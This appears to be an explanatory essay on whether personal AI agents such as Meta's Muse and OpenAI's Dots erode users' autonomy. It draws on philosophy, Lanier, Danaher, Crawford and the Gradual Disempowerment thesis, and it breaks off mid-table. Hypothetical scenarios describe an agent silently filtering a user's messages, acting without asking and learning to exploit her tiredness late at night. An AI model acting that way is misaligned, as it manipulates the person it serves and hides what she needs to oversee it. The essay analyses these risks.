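# Do Personal AI Agents Erode Human Autonomy? The Arguments and the Evidence

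## What are personal AI agents, and what would it mean to lose agency to one?

A personal AI agent is an AI assistant that runs in the background, has access to a person's accounts, offers suggestions unasked and carries out tasks. Meta and OpenAI released such agents to consumers in September 2026, and several smaller products do similar work. Critics fear that an assistant that filters what people see and steers what they choose will erode their ability to run their own lives. Defenders answer that people have always handed chores to others, that delegation frees them for what they care about, and that the user stays in control. The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments, partly because "agency" and "autonomy" have several meanings, and partly because hardly anyone has used an agent for long.

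### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot responds to a message and then stops. It can draft an email, but its user still has to read the draft, paste it into a mail program and send it. An agent can write and send the email itself. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a colleague's message, works out what the user would probably want to say, and sends the reply.

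Both kinds of product use a large language model, a program that produces text. In an agent, surrounding software treats some of that text as commands, such as "open this page" or "search the inbox for the invoice". The software carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which produces the next command. This cycle repeats until the task is done or the software stops to ask the user. Many chatbots already run this cycle when they search the web. A personal agent differs from them in what can start the cycle, what information it uses and what actions it may take.

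An ordinary chatbot runs only when the user starts it, but a personal agent can also start at a set time or in response to an event in a connected account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe, for example, a summary that ChatGPT prepares when new information arrives in a channel the user has asked it to monitor. The agent runs on a computer owned or rented by its operator (the company that builds and runs it), so it keeps working while the user's phone is off. It draws on the user's mail, calendar and files, and on a memory. The software stores notes on what the user has said and preferred, and later adds the relevant ones to the model's input. An agent with a note that its user hates early flights can leave them out of a search three months later. The agent can send messages the user did not ask for and take actions in the user's name, such as adding a calendar entry or making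 a purchase.

Individually, these features are old. Spam filters have sorted mail for decades, and calendar programs send reminders. The Straits Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026), a reprint from The Economist, recalls that Apple bought the assistant Siri in 2010 and calls it "disappointingly moronic". The combination is new, because one program now reads the mail, chooses what to mention, proposes an action and carries it out.

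Companies often call these agents "always-on". OpenAI's *Introducing dots* uses the phrase for agents that keep working by themselves. Such an agent learns about the user's day from the accounts it can access and from what the user types or says to it. The phrase can also suggest a microphone that is always open, but constant listening is a feature of certain wearables, such as the Friend pendant and the Bee wristband, which pick up the wearer's conversations through the day.

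### One day with an agent

Ruth is invented, as are the times and most of the numbers in her day. The events match things Meta or OpenAI advertises. For instance, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists the internet bill, the cheaper television, the apartment search and the clash at the volunteer event.

| Time | What happens | The agent's part |
|---|---|---|
| 7:10 | A text greets Ruth with the news from her inbox. Of the 43 emails that arrived overnight, it mentions four. | Selects |
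| 8:30 | A second text points out that her internet bill has gone up and sets out two cheaper offers. | Selects, suggests |
| 10:05 | A colleague asks to move Thursday's meeting. The agent replies that Friday at two suits Ruth, and changes her calendar. | Acts |
| 12:40 | The television she bought three weeks ago now costs $300 less. The agent has checked the shop's price-match policy and proposes a refund request. Ruth approves it, and the agent sends it. | Suggests, then acts |
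| 15:00 | Some 200 new apartments have come onto the market. Ruth receives five. | Selects |
| 17:30 | Two shifts clash at the volunteer event she is organising. The agent proposes a new rota and, once she agrees, writes to the volunteers. | Suggests, then acts |
| 19:15 | A half-hour run appears in tomorrow's calendar, the next step in an exercise plan she asked for in October. | Acts |

Ruth started none of these seven events that day. Some carried out wishes she had expressed earlier, since she had given the agent a budget for the apartment and asked for the exercise plan. She explicitly approved the refund and the rota, but she had no part in moving the meeting.

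Selection is the easiest of the agent's contributions to overlook. Ruth can turn down a suggestion because she sees it, and she can usually discover an action afterwards, if only by opening her calendar. But she won't see the 39 emails the agent left out of its morning text unless she opens the inbox herself. Selection is also part of the agent's suggestions and actions. Itchose the two internet offers from a larger market, and Friday at two from several free hours.

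### The products in December 2026

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, at first only for adults in the United States. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps with people's goals and suggests ideas". Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which holds both the agent and the person's data. People message it in a separate app or in WhatsApp, and according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), they can name it, give it an avatar and adjust how it communicates. Its tasks range from sending an email or booking travel to setting up a business. In the announcement quoted by ABC News, Meta said that Muse helps a user turn a goal into a plan and then pursues it without further prompting. To do so, it can use websites, complete forms and negotiate for the user.

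Muse reached Britain on 24 November, with support for local shops and travel services (Levytam, 2026, *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*). It reached the European Union on 7 December. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) suggests uses for Europeans such as booking a ski weekend in the French Alps and finding clothes from the Reels, or short videos, that a user has saved. The second use connects the agent to Meta's older social media business, which makes most of its money from advertising.

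Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has a larger role in mind for such agents. In an August essay reported by Fortune (2026), he imagined an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf", monitors its owner's sleep, watches him train and gives feedback. On weekends it plans recipes for him and his daughter, orders the ingredients and offers suggestions while they bake. Such an agent would take part in family life as well as run errands.

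OpenAI unveiled Dots, its personal AI agents, on 29 September. In a speech, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared handing work to a Dot with delegating to a chief of staff (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do without asking. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and learns its owner's preferences, way of thinking and standards for good work with use. On 28 October OpenAI began letting some American subscribers text with their Dots. The Dots also text first, with updates that may be relevant, but they cannot see the user's other text conversations.

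At first, OpenAI offered Dots only to adults on expensive plans and excluded personal accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. On 2 December it opened Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and to those regions. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this lowered the price of the cheapest individual plan with Dots from $100 to $20 a month. OpenAI credited more efficient models for the change. A month earlier, a senior manager had conceded that Dots were "compute-heavy".

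What a Dot can do depends on what its owner connects. It can browse, send emails and buy things. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that it can now also sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager, and that purchases through ChatGPT's wallet need the user's approval. A Dot can also be given an ongoing task, such as watching an internet bill, and will soon have its own email address (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). People who write to Ruth may then be writing to her agent.

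The start-up Instinct also released an agent at about the same time as Meta, and Forlini counts both it and Muse among the rivals of Dots. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has Claude Duet. OpenClaw is open-source software that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first published under another name in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and checks at intervals whether anything needs doing. Someone who installs it is their own operator, although a company usually still supplies the language model.

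### Agency and autonomy

In software, an agent is a program that acts for somebody, while in philosophy it is anyone who acts. Agency is the capacity to form aims and act effectively on them. Autonomy also requires that people govern their choices by values and reasons they would, on reflection, accept as their own.

A personal AI agent can affect someone's power to get what they want and their autonomy differently. If Ruth wants an apartment, her agent can increase that power by going through more listings in an afternoon than she could in a week. Whether her choice is autonomous depends on other things, including whether the agent picked the five listings it showed her by criteria she would endorse.

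Delegating a task does not in itself reduce a person's agency or autonomy. Someone who hires an accountant still decides how much to save, and can change accountants. A person would lose agency to an assistant only if she stopped forming the aims it pursues, or could no longer act on them without it. She would lose autonomy only if she kept making choices but the values and reasons behind them were no longer her own. The claim that agents erode autonomy concerns thousands of small choices and the habits they form, since a person can make one badly steered purchase and still govern herself.

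Philosophers disagree about what makes a choice a person's own. One influential view is that the person must endorse the desire behind it. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires, such as a smoker's wish not to be moved by her craving. He imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict wants not to act on it, so when he does, he acts from a desire he has disowned. The willing addict is content to be moved by it. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), emphasized the capacity of autonomous people to reflect critically on their first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values.

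A person's higher-order values might themselves have come from someone else. A cult member, for example, may endorse his obedience at every level of reflection. Dworkin had addressed this problem in an earlier essay by requiring "procedural independence", meaning that deception or manipulation must not have corrupted the reflection itself. The requirement applies directly to an assistant that discusses its user's goals with her every day, because those conversations can also shape the standards she would use to judge its help.

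Relational accounts of autonomy start from the fact that nobody acquires or keeps the capacity for self-government alone. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several of these accounts in *Relational Autonomy* (2000), a book of essays in feminist philosophy. On the modest version, upbringing, friendships and institutions are among the causes of people's ability to reflect and choose. On the stronger version, standing in the right relations to others is part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana defended such a view in *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998): a person whose life is under someone else's control lacks autonomy, even if she sincerely embraces the arrangement. Critics object that this lets a theorist overrule a competent adult's considered view of her own life. The view is useful here because it directs attention to power, and so to whether a user can inspect her agent,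 contest what it does and stop using it.

Psychologists instead usually measure felt autonomy, a person's own report of having chosen freely, which may differ from whether they did. Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness to thrive. It defines autonomy as the experience of acting willingly, without a sense of pressure. This does not require independence, so a patient who follows her doctor's advice because she agrees with it acts autonomously. Researchers ask people to rate statements about, for example, how much choice and freedom they feel in what they do. Experimenters can compare these ratings across groups, which is hard to do with endorsement on reflection, but the ratings cannot register an influence that the person never notices.

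Suppose that Ruth tells her agent in October that she wants to spend less. Dinners cost money, so the agent starts leaving dinner invitations out of the text it sends her each morning. By December she has saved $600 and seen her friends twice. Her felt autonomy is high. If asked, she will say that she has been making her own choices, since nobody pressed her and she never saw the invitations.

Suppose somebody now shows Ruth the filter. If she is dismayed because her friends matter more to her than $600, then on the endorsement account she did not choose her quiet autumn autonomously, however free she felt. If she doesn't mind and keeps the filter, the filter passes that test. A relational theorist could still object that Ruth had no way of finding the filter herself, that the operator can change it overnight, and that she no longer sees the friends who might have questioned it. People can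 also feel less autonomous than they are. If the agent nags Ruth to go running, as she asked it to, she may feel pushed around even though she endorses the plan whenever she thinks about it. A survey finding that users of agents feel as free as ever would therefore leave much of the dispute open.

### Nudges, choice architecture and manipulation

Choice architecture is the way options are selected, ordered, worded and preset for the person choosing. Some arrangement is unavoidable, since a list has to begin with something. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in *Nudge* (2008). They define a nudge as any feature of the choice architecture that predictably shifts behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives, and that people can easily avoid. Placing fruit at eye level in a canteen counts as a nudge, but banning junk food doesn't, because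 it removes an option.

A digital nudge works through software, as a preset option, a ranking or a timed reminder. Ruth's day contains several. One internet offer appears above the other, the reply to her colleague proposes Friday before anyone has mentioned Monday, and the run stays in her calendar unless she deletes it. All of these may serve her well. Designers use the term "dark pattern" for an interface that leads people into choices that serve the seller and that they would not otherwise make, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel.

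In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion gives a person reasons and lets her weigh them. Coercion removes her acceptable alternatives, and she knows it. A manipulator secretly exploits a weakness in how she makes decisions, so that she believes the decision was her own. On this account, manipulation harms her autonomy because someone else has interfered in her reasoning without her knowledge.

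Ruth's internet contract shows the differences. If the agent explains that the new offer is $15 a month cheaper and runs for two years, it persuades her. If it puts that offer at the top of the list, it nudges her. If the operator threatened to lock her out of her account until she switched, it would be coercing her. And if the agent has found that Ruth agrees to almost anything after eleven at night and holds the offer back until then, it manipulates her, even if everything it tells her is true.

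Not everyone accepts that manipulation has to be hidden. A guilt trip can work on someone who sees what is going on. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), argued that manipulators are distinguished by their carelessness about whether their influence helps the other person see her reasons. A definition that covers both hidden and open manipulation would include any influence that works by hidden means or by exploiting a weakness instead of by giving reasons. Many nudges fall outside even this definition. For example, a reminder that a bill is due tomorrow works openly and gives its reader a reason to act.

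Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also treat manipulation as intentional, which is hard to apply to software. An operator might train its agent to get more of its suggestions accepted, and the agent might learn to text Ruth late at night, when she is tired, without any employee choosing or noticing the tactic. Nobody would have meant to exploit her tiredness, though the operator did choose the goal. The texts would still bypass her judgement, just as they would if someone had planned them, and that effect matters more than the missing intention when we ask what agents do to autonomy.

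## What is the argument that personal agents erode autonomy?

Critics of personal AI agents rarely set their argument out in full. Put together from several of them, it runs as follows:

1. A personal agent stands between its user and much of the world, because her messages, purchases and news pass through it.
2. It decides which of these reach her.
3. By selecting, ordering and wording her options, it can steer what she chooses.
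4. Its operator has reasons to steer her towards choices she would not otherwise make.
5. She cannot notice the steering, and she cannot easily leave if she does.
6. So, over time, her choices stop being her own.

Access, selection and steering give the agent power over its user. The operator's interests give it a motive to use that power, and the user's ignorance and dependence leave her without a defence. This does not necessarily mean that the agent will erode her autonomy, because the operator may hold back for fear of losing customers or breaking the law.

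### What would count as evidence

How much an agent controls what Ruth sees depends on how much she still sees without it. She may well scroll through her whole inbox at lunch, for example. Records of what people open, read and buy outside the agent would show how common this is. Nobody disputes that agents select what to show users, since operators advertise it, but what they leave out matters. To study this, a researcher could ask users to sort a day's messages themselves and compare their selection with the agent's.

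To test for steering, researchers would need experiments that give two randomly chosen groups the same options, change only the order or wording, and compare what the groups choose. A difference would show influence over that one choice, but the argument needs influence that lasts for months or spreads to other kinds of choice. The operator's motive is easier to document. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* points out that Google and Meta earn their money from advertising and Amazon from its marketplace. Proving that an operator acts on such a motive would be harder, because someone would have to find recommendations that change when a sponsor pays.

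Researchers can test whether users notice an agent's influence by planting a biased selection and counting how many spot it. A separate test of how hard it is to leave would measure what users lose by switching, including the agent's memory of them and its connections to their accounts. The conclusion that agents erode autonomy is the hardest to test, because researchers would have to show people how the agent had influenced them and ask whether they wanted to keep that influence.

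### Maes's assistants and Lanier's reply

The dispute is more than thirty years old. In July 1994 Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT's Media Lab, published "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload" in *Communications of the ACM*. Computer users then relied on what designers call direct manipulation, in which they started every task themselves and monitored everything that happened. Maes thought untrained people could not use the coming networks this way. She proposed "indirect management", in which the user and a software agent both start exchanges, watch for events and carry out tasks. The interface designer Ben Shneiderman later debated her on whether this approach should replace direct manipulation.

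*Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes on the article, lists four ways such an agent would learn: imitating its user, noting her praise and corrections, following explicit instructions, and asking other people's agents for advice. Maes described four example agents, which sorted mail, scheduled meetings, filtered news, and picked books or music. Ruth's agent sorted mail and scheduled meetings before eleven in the morning.

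Maes also asked how users could feel comfortable delegating to a program. If an engineer built expertise into an agent, its user might not know how it worked or where it would fail. An agent that started with little knowledge and learned from its user could adapt to that person. In a 1995 interview with Wired, Maes hoped that agents would make people feel "more in control". She was promising a feeling of autonomy, which she doubted better interfaces alone could provide.

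In *Agents of Alienation* (1995), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil". He raised several practical objections that anticipate the modern argument. He argued that if people see the world through agents, advertisers will learn to control the agents. Agents will also resemble one another more than people do, and so will narrow what reaches people. And an agent's picture of its user will be a cartoon that reinforces itself. In his example, a program infers from someone's interest in Balinese ritual that she likes travel, and offers her a travel game show.

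His main objection was that users limit themselves to suit the software. A user first defers to a program because it has a reputation for being smart. She comes to think of the program as a person, and then of herself as something like a computer. Without noticing, she confines herself to the categories the software contains. An agent makes this worse because it also holds a model of her, and she drifts towards behaviour that fits the model. On this account, an agent can erode a person's autonomy even if its operator isn't trying to get anything from her.

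Lanier offered little evidence beyond his impression that people who used the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, changed their own behavior to make it look clever. Part of his objection is also weaker now, because people can ask a language model for things in almost any words and have less need to fit their wishes into a programmer's categories. But a modern agent still chooses what to show a user based on its notes about her. If it has noted that she hates early flights, it may leave out a cheap one that she would have got up at five to catch.

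He accepted that users would be safe if they could inspect and edit what the agent did, but by his definition, a program that they took responsibility for understanding and editing would no longer be an agent. In *My Problem with Agents*, written for Wired, he responded to the claim by Maes and her colleague Nicholas Negroponte that agents would give ordinary people the kind of staff only the rich could afford. He argued that firms with inside knowledge of how agents choose would attract them "like flowers wooing bees", and everyone else would become invisible. He thought the danger would be even greater if agents shopped for medicine or a child's education.

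### Danaher's test

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher set out the objection as two premises and a conclusion, which makes it easier to check. The first premise is that autonomy and responsibility are essential for meaning, happiness and self-fulfilment. The second is that widespread use of AI assistants undermines autonomy and responsibility. The conclusion is that such use also undermines meaning, happiness and self-fulfilment. Danaher granted the first premise and examined the second, where he found two threats.

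One threat is that assistants can cut the link between what a person chooses and what happens. Danaher imagines proudly telling his partner that he has vacuumed, when a robot did it on an automatic cycle. He can take credit for buying the robot and little else. He finds this acceptable for chores, because it saves effort for activities that matter more. The other threat is that an assistant may filter and arrange a person's options so that he acts on reasons or beliefs that are not his own. Danaher took this worry from David Krakauer, who feared that recommender systems weaken people's ability to explore and judge, and from the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who wrote of "invisible barbed wire" around people who believe they can go anywhere.

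Danaher tested these fears against three conditions for an autonomous choice, which he took from the philosopher Joseph Raz. The chooser must understand some rationale for the choice, have an adequate range of valuable options, and be free from coercion and manipulation. Danaher argued that people still meet the first condition as long as they weigh several recommendations or have reasons for deferring to the assistant. He saw serious trouble only if deferring became automatic. He thought assistants might even help with the range of options, since nobody can sift through all the books and films on offer, although he noted mixed evidence on whether too much choice paralyses people.

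Danaher worried most about manipulation. A few profit-seeking companies build most assistants, and an assistant can keep adjusting a person's options based on their past behaviour, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls hypernudging. But Danaher thought critics exaggerated how new this was. He argued that nobody's preferences are wholly of their own making, and that the Church shaped the choices of ordinary Europeans in pervasive and restrictive ways for centuries. He also argued that personalised systems often serve preferences their users have expressed, that the public knows whom to blame when a few well-known companies control a technology, and that people can refuse to use it.

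He concluded that there is "no hard and fast answer". He suggested avoiding an assistant when the options are few enough to manage alone and the motives or power of the company behind it are abhorrent. In the opposite case, he thought the risks were small and the benefits large.

Some of this reassurance has weakened since 2018, when Danaher could write that assistants mainly replaced mental effort and that people still decided whether to act on a suggestion. Ruth's agent moved her meeting without asking, so the link is now severed in her dealings with colleagues as well as in the vacuuming. Danaher also relied on people's own judgement of whether a choice had made them happy, which he called authoritative. But people can judge only the choices they know about, and Ruth did not know about her dinner invitations.

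### From assistants that advise to agents that persuade

By 2024 companies were preparing to sell assistants that could act. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a report written mostly by employees of Google DeepMind and Google, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) defined such an assistant as one that plans and carries out sequences of actions on its user's behalf, in line with her expectations. They argued that its most useful features, its ability to act, to speak her language and to adapt to her, also expose her to improper influence. They expected people to consult assistants about long-term plans and even which goals to pursue in life. Dworkin's requirement of "procedural independence" would matter most for an assistant in that role.

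Gabriel and colleagues wanted relationships with assistants to preserve autonomy and to avoid unwarranted emotional entanglement and material dependence. They did not conclude that assistants must erode autonomy. They also held that a well-designed assistant should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. Their account therefore gives some weight to an operator's wishes, which the critics treat mainly as a source of danger. They said that existing tests mostly examined the model by itself, and so could miss what happens to the people who use it.

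In *AI Agents Will Be Manipulation Engines* (2024), Kate Crawford, who studies the politics of AI, predicted that companies would sell agents as the equivalent of an unpaid personal assistant and make them friendly so that people would give them access to their lives. The friendliness would hide whose interests the agent served. Crawford argued that older forms of power relied on visible censorship and propaganda, whereas an agent shapes what she calls perspective, the picture of the world from which a person starts to choose. To the objection that dissatisfied users will leave, she answered that agents will be so comfortable that questioning them will seem absurd.

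Her essay makes a prediction and cites no measurements of how agents affect their users. Her point about comfort also makes her position hard to test. If she would take users' unhappiness as evidence of harm and their happiness as evidence that agents have lulled them, no survey of users could count against her. Evidence about the agent's behaviour could, for example, if it showed that the agent made the same recommendations whether or not a sponsor paid.

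Louis Rosenberg (2026), another pioneer of virtual reality, described how the influence might work. He compares an AI agent to a prosthetic that a person wears. He objects to the common remark that AI is just a tool, and to Steve Jobs's comparison of the personal computer to a bicycle for the mind. A tool amplifies what a person does while the person stays in control. An agent also takes input from its user, but it then produces output that influences her, observes her reaction, and adjusts what it says next. Engineers use this kind of feedback loop to hold a machine at a target. In Rosenberg's version, the loop controls the user, and a sponsor may have set the target.

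Rosenberg was thinking of glasses, pendants and earbuds that see and hear what the wearer does. Muse and Dots mostly learn from text messages and connected accounts, so they get slower and coarser feedback, such as whether Ruth approves a proposal. Feedback loops are also not always harmful. A good running coach, for example, watches how her pupil responds and changes her advice. Rosenberg would still ban agents from using feedback loops to talk people into anything they had not explicitly asked for help with. Even when they had asked, he would allow the loops only in medicine, health and education, and only if the person opts in case by case.

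A November 2023 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, describes an assistant that whispers names, facts and apt remarks into its user's ear. It argues that an assistant this persuasive endangers its user's autonomy even if it aims to benefit her. Although users could switch the assistant off, the essay predicts that few would want to once conversation without help had come to feel like "social nakedness".

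### Which versions survive if a step fails

An operator may have no reason to steer the user, as when Ruth installs OpenClaw on her own computer and becomes her own operator. Crawford's fear of commercial manipulation would then largely disappear, but Lanier's objection would still apply, since he thinks users diminish themselves without anyone's encouragement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports another argument that would still apply, by the philosopher Marchegiani. Marchegiani holds that falsely believing a conversational system is humanlike weakens the connection between what a user intends and what she does. If Ruth confides in her agent because she thinks it cares about her, she is not doing what she thinks she is doing.

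If agents instead turn out to be poor at steering people, and people mostly ignore the order and wording of their options, Crawford's and Rosenberg's arguments would lose most of their force. Danaher's concern about the severed link would remain, because an agent that acts without asking doesn't need to influence anyone's choice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people may keep nominal authority over a task but have no moral connection to its result. Frequent requests for approval may not help, because people may start to approve them without thinking. Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, where control requires that the assistant respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people involved and that somebody understand it well enough to answer for what it does. They doubt that anyone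 can yet turn this into design requirements for a product with so many uses.

The argument would be much weaker if users could both notice the steering and leave without much loss. Hidden influence would be rare, and people who stayed would at least know what they were accepting. But the freedom to leave does little by itself, since a user who sees nothing wrong has no reason to leave. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that people may cede information and autonomy to agents too gradually to notice. Relational theorists such as Oshana depend heavily on the claim that users can't both notice steering and leave easily. They don't need proof that an operator steers anyone, though, because they consider its unchecked power to do so bad enough.

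Defenders often answer that the user has the final say, which is a good reply to the charge that agents coerce people but a weak one to the charge that agents select people's options. As *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues, having the final choice of whether to use an AI's work does not by itself give someone control over the action the AI carries out. Ruth can turn down all five apartments, but she can't choose any of the other 195 unless she goes looking for them.

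The last step may fail even if every premise is true. Suppose Ruth learns that the internet offer at the top of her list came from a sponsor, and she doesn't mind. She may be paying too much and may have a complaint as a customer. But on the endorsement account, she has not lost her autonomy if she would have accepted that influence on reflection.

### What experts expect

In the summer of 2022, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technologists, academics, business people and activists whether, by 2035, designers would build AI systems that let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions in their lives. Pew's *The Future of Human Agency*, published in February 2023, reports that 56% of the 540 respondents said no and 44% said yes.

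The figures are weak evidence for the argument. Pew Research Center calls the canvass nonscientific and says that its results apply only to the respondents. The organisers emailed more than 10,000 people and encouraged them to pass the link on, so those who answered were a small, self-selected group. Almost three quarters of those who gave their location were in North America. Pew also describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that users will have control, which mixes wishes with forecasts. The canvass closed more than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

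The question also concerned design, and how well a system is designed does not determine whether a person keeps their autonomy. One respondent complained in a blog post, also called *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), that the question could mean several things. The respondent thought controllable technology would exist, but that it was not at all clear people would use it.

The written answers are more useful than the percentages because they show where the respondents disagreed. Christopher Savage, a lawyer, expected organisations with an interest in steering people to build most of the systems. Paul Jones, an information scientist, observed that people can change a search engine's default settings but almost never do. Robert Atkinson, who runs a technology think tank, replied that people will be able to overrule most systems, and that no company can sell one that fails to improve its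 customers' lives. Atkinson assumes that customers can tell whether their lives have improved, which the critics deny.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newer study of 272 experts, defines the danger more directly, as a loss of human agency and autonomy that may include feeling disempowered, becoming unable to shape a fulfilling life and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". This definition combines losses of the feeling of autonomy, of agency and of skill, though a person can suffer any of them without the others. Panellists disagreed about who should be responsible for the risk. One put the main responsibility on users, who decide what to delegate. Another shifted it towards developers, because they set the objectives and constraints that determine how much autonomy remains.

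### From one user to a whole society

Many people could lose some autonomy to their agents without humanity losing control of its future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how humanity could lose that control even if AI never suddenly seizes power. It argues that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread.

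If AI systems take over this work, both kinds of influence weaken. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true in some oil states. Problems in one institution can then spread to others, for example when companies use profits from automation to influence law and public opinion. Eventually, people could no longer control resources or affect outcomes, and might struggle to meet even their basic needs.

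Personal agents play a limited part in this argument. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to experience culture increasingly through AI intermediaries that select, interpret and personalise it, and expect AI to make more of the decisions that consumers now make. As more of social life runs through such systems, people who do without them are at a disadvantage, like people who go to court without a lawyer today. The paper describes this outcome as "not obviously bad in and of itself", though it would leave people less able to steer their culture.

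The argument needs three more premises to show that losses like Ruth's add up to a loss for society. First, the losses must skew people's choices in the same direction. If agents misled a million people in a million different ways, many of the errors would cancel out in a market or an election. A few operators using similar models could lead many people into the same errors, which is a modern form of Lanier's bottleneck. Second, the losses must affect the decisions by which people control institutions. An agent that steers Ruth towards one television has not changed how she votes. Third, institutions must come to rely less on people, which depends mainly on the automation of work.

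Society could also lose control even if every personal agent served its user faithfully. Kulveit and colleagues note that institutions may drift away from human interests even when each AI system does what it was asked. Ruth's agent might find her the ideal apartment in the same month that her employer replaces her with software. The loss of individual autonomy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for gradual disempowerment.

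The scenario also requires that nobody stops the process in time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaves out people who understand what is happening, organise and fight back. He objects for the same reason to a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation by AI assistants is one of several harms that build up to a collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that the winners in one institution can use their power to weaken the others, citing the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence policy and culture. That example gives some support to both sides, since many governments did restrict smoking, but only after decades of avoidable deaths. Personal agents could matter most at this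 point. People can resist a harm only if they learn of it and still trust their own judgement enough to object, and an agent that filters their news and advises them every day could affect both.

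## How does an assistant that filters information change what its user knows?

An agent can change what its user knows without persuading her of anything. When Ruth's agent left the dinner invitations out of its morning text, she never learned that her friends had asked, though it gave her no false belief about them. A filter can also shift a person's opinions if most of what it lets through favours one side. Experiments on search engines and social media have mostly measured these shifts in opinion, so they provide less evidence about the loss of facts, which is the more immediate risk when an agent sorts someone's private mail.

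### How 120 messages become ten

Suppose Ruth receives 120 messages on an ordinary day and her agent shows her ten. The agent first collects the messages, but only from accounts she has connected. If she has linked her email but not the group chat in which her neighbours discuss the building, the agent will leave out their discussion without saying that anything is missing. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that someone supervising an agent may see only its final output, even when the important events happened earlier, such as while it was retrieving information.

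The agent then estimates how much each message matters to Ruth. The software may compute a score, or it may give the language model the whole batch, along with notes from the agent's memory, and ask which messages deserve attention. Ruth doesn't see the estimates or the notes behind them, such as the one about spending less that led the agent to leave out her dinner invitations.

Next the agent leaves the 110 messages with the lowest estimates in Ruth's inbox without mentioning them, and summarises the other ten. If her landlord writes that the boiler inspection is on Tuesday and that tenants who don't confirm by Friday will pay $80, the summary "Boiler inspection on Tuesday" would be accurate but could still cost her $80. She would have to open the original to notice the omission, which is the work she wanted the agent to save her. The agent also puts the ten in order, but Ruth can't see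 which message came eleventh and was left out.

Finally, the agent chooses when to interrupt Ruth. In *Profoundly Proactive*, an account of trying Muse and Dots, Siegler (2026) warns that people will turn off an assistant that is too eager. Operators therefore have a reason to make their agents interrupt less often. If an afternoon passes without an interruption, Ruth can't tell whether no messages came or the agent is holding three for the evening summary.

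Now suppose that the agent judges well, and only 1% of the messages it drops matter to Ruth. That makes 1.1 messages a day, or about 33 a month. Even if all ten messages it shows her each day matter, an agent that is right about 99% of what it drops still misses about one in ten of the messages that matter to her.

Ruth can't easily correct these errors, because she usually doesn't know when the agent has dropped something important. If it shows her something useless, she notices and can tell it to stop. She learns of some omissions when a friend phones or the landlord sends a bill, but a friend who gets no answer may just stop inviting her. To check the filter, Ruth could ask for ten randomly chosen dropped messages each day. In a month she would read 300 of the 3,300 and find about three of the 33 that mattered. That might show her what kind of mistake the agent makes, but she would have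 to read twice as many messages.

A user would also miss things without an agent, since anyone who skims 120 messages a day overlooks a few. Siegler's agents have reminded him of deadlines buried in messages and found related emails he might not have found. He expects email to turn into a to-do list that an assistant curates. Such an agent could leave its user better informed on balance while keeping her from noticing its mistakes.

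### How learning can narrow the selection

An agent can learn what Ruth cares about from the messages she opens. But she can open only the messages it shows her, so its earlier choices shape the data it learns from. Lanier predicted in 1995 that an agent's picture of its user would reinforce itself, and simple arithmetic shows how that could happen.

Suppose half of Ruth's messages concern work and half come from friends. In the first week, the agent shows her five of each a day. She opens 80% of the work messages she sees and 60% of those from friends. Each week, the agent divides the ten daily places in proportion to how many messages of each kind she opened the week before.

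| Week | Work messages shown per day | Friends' messages shown per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 9.1 | 0.9 |

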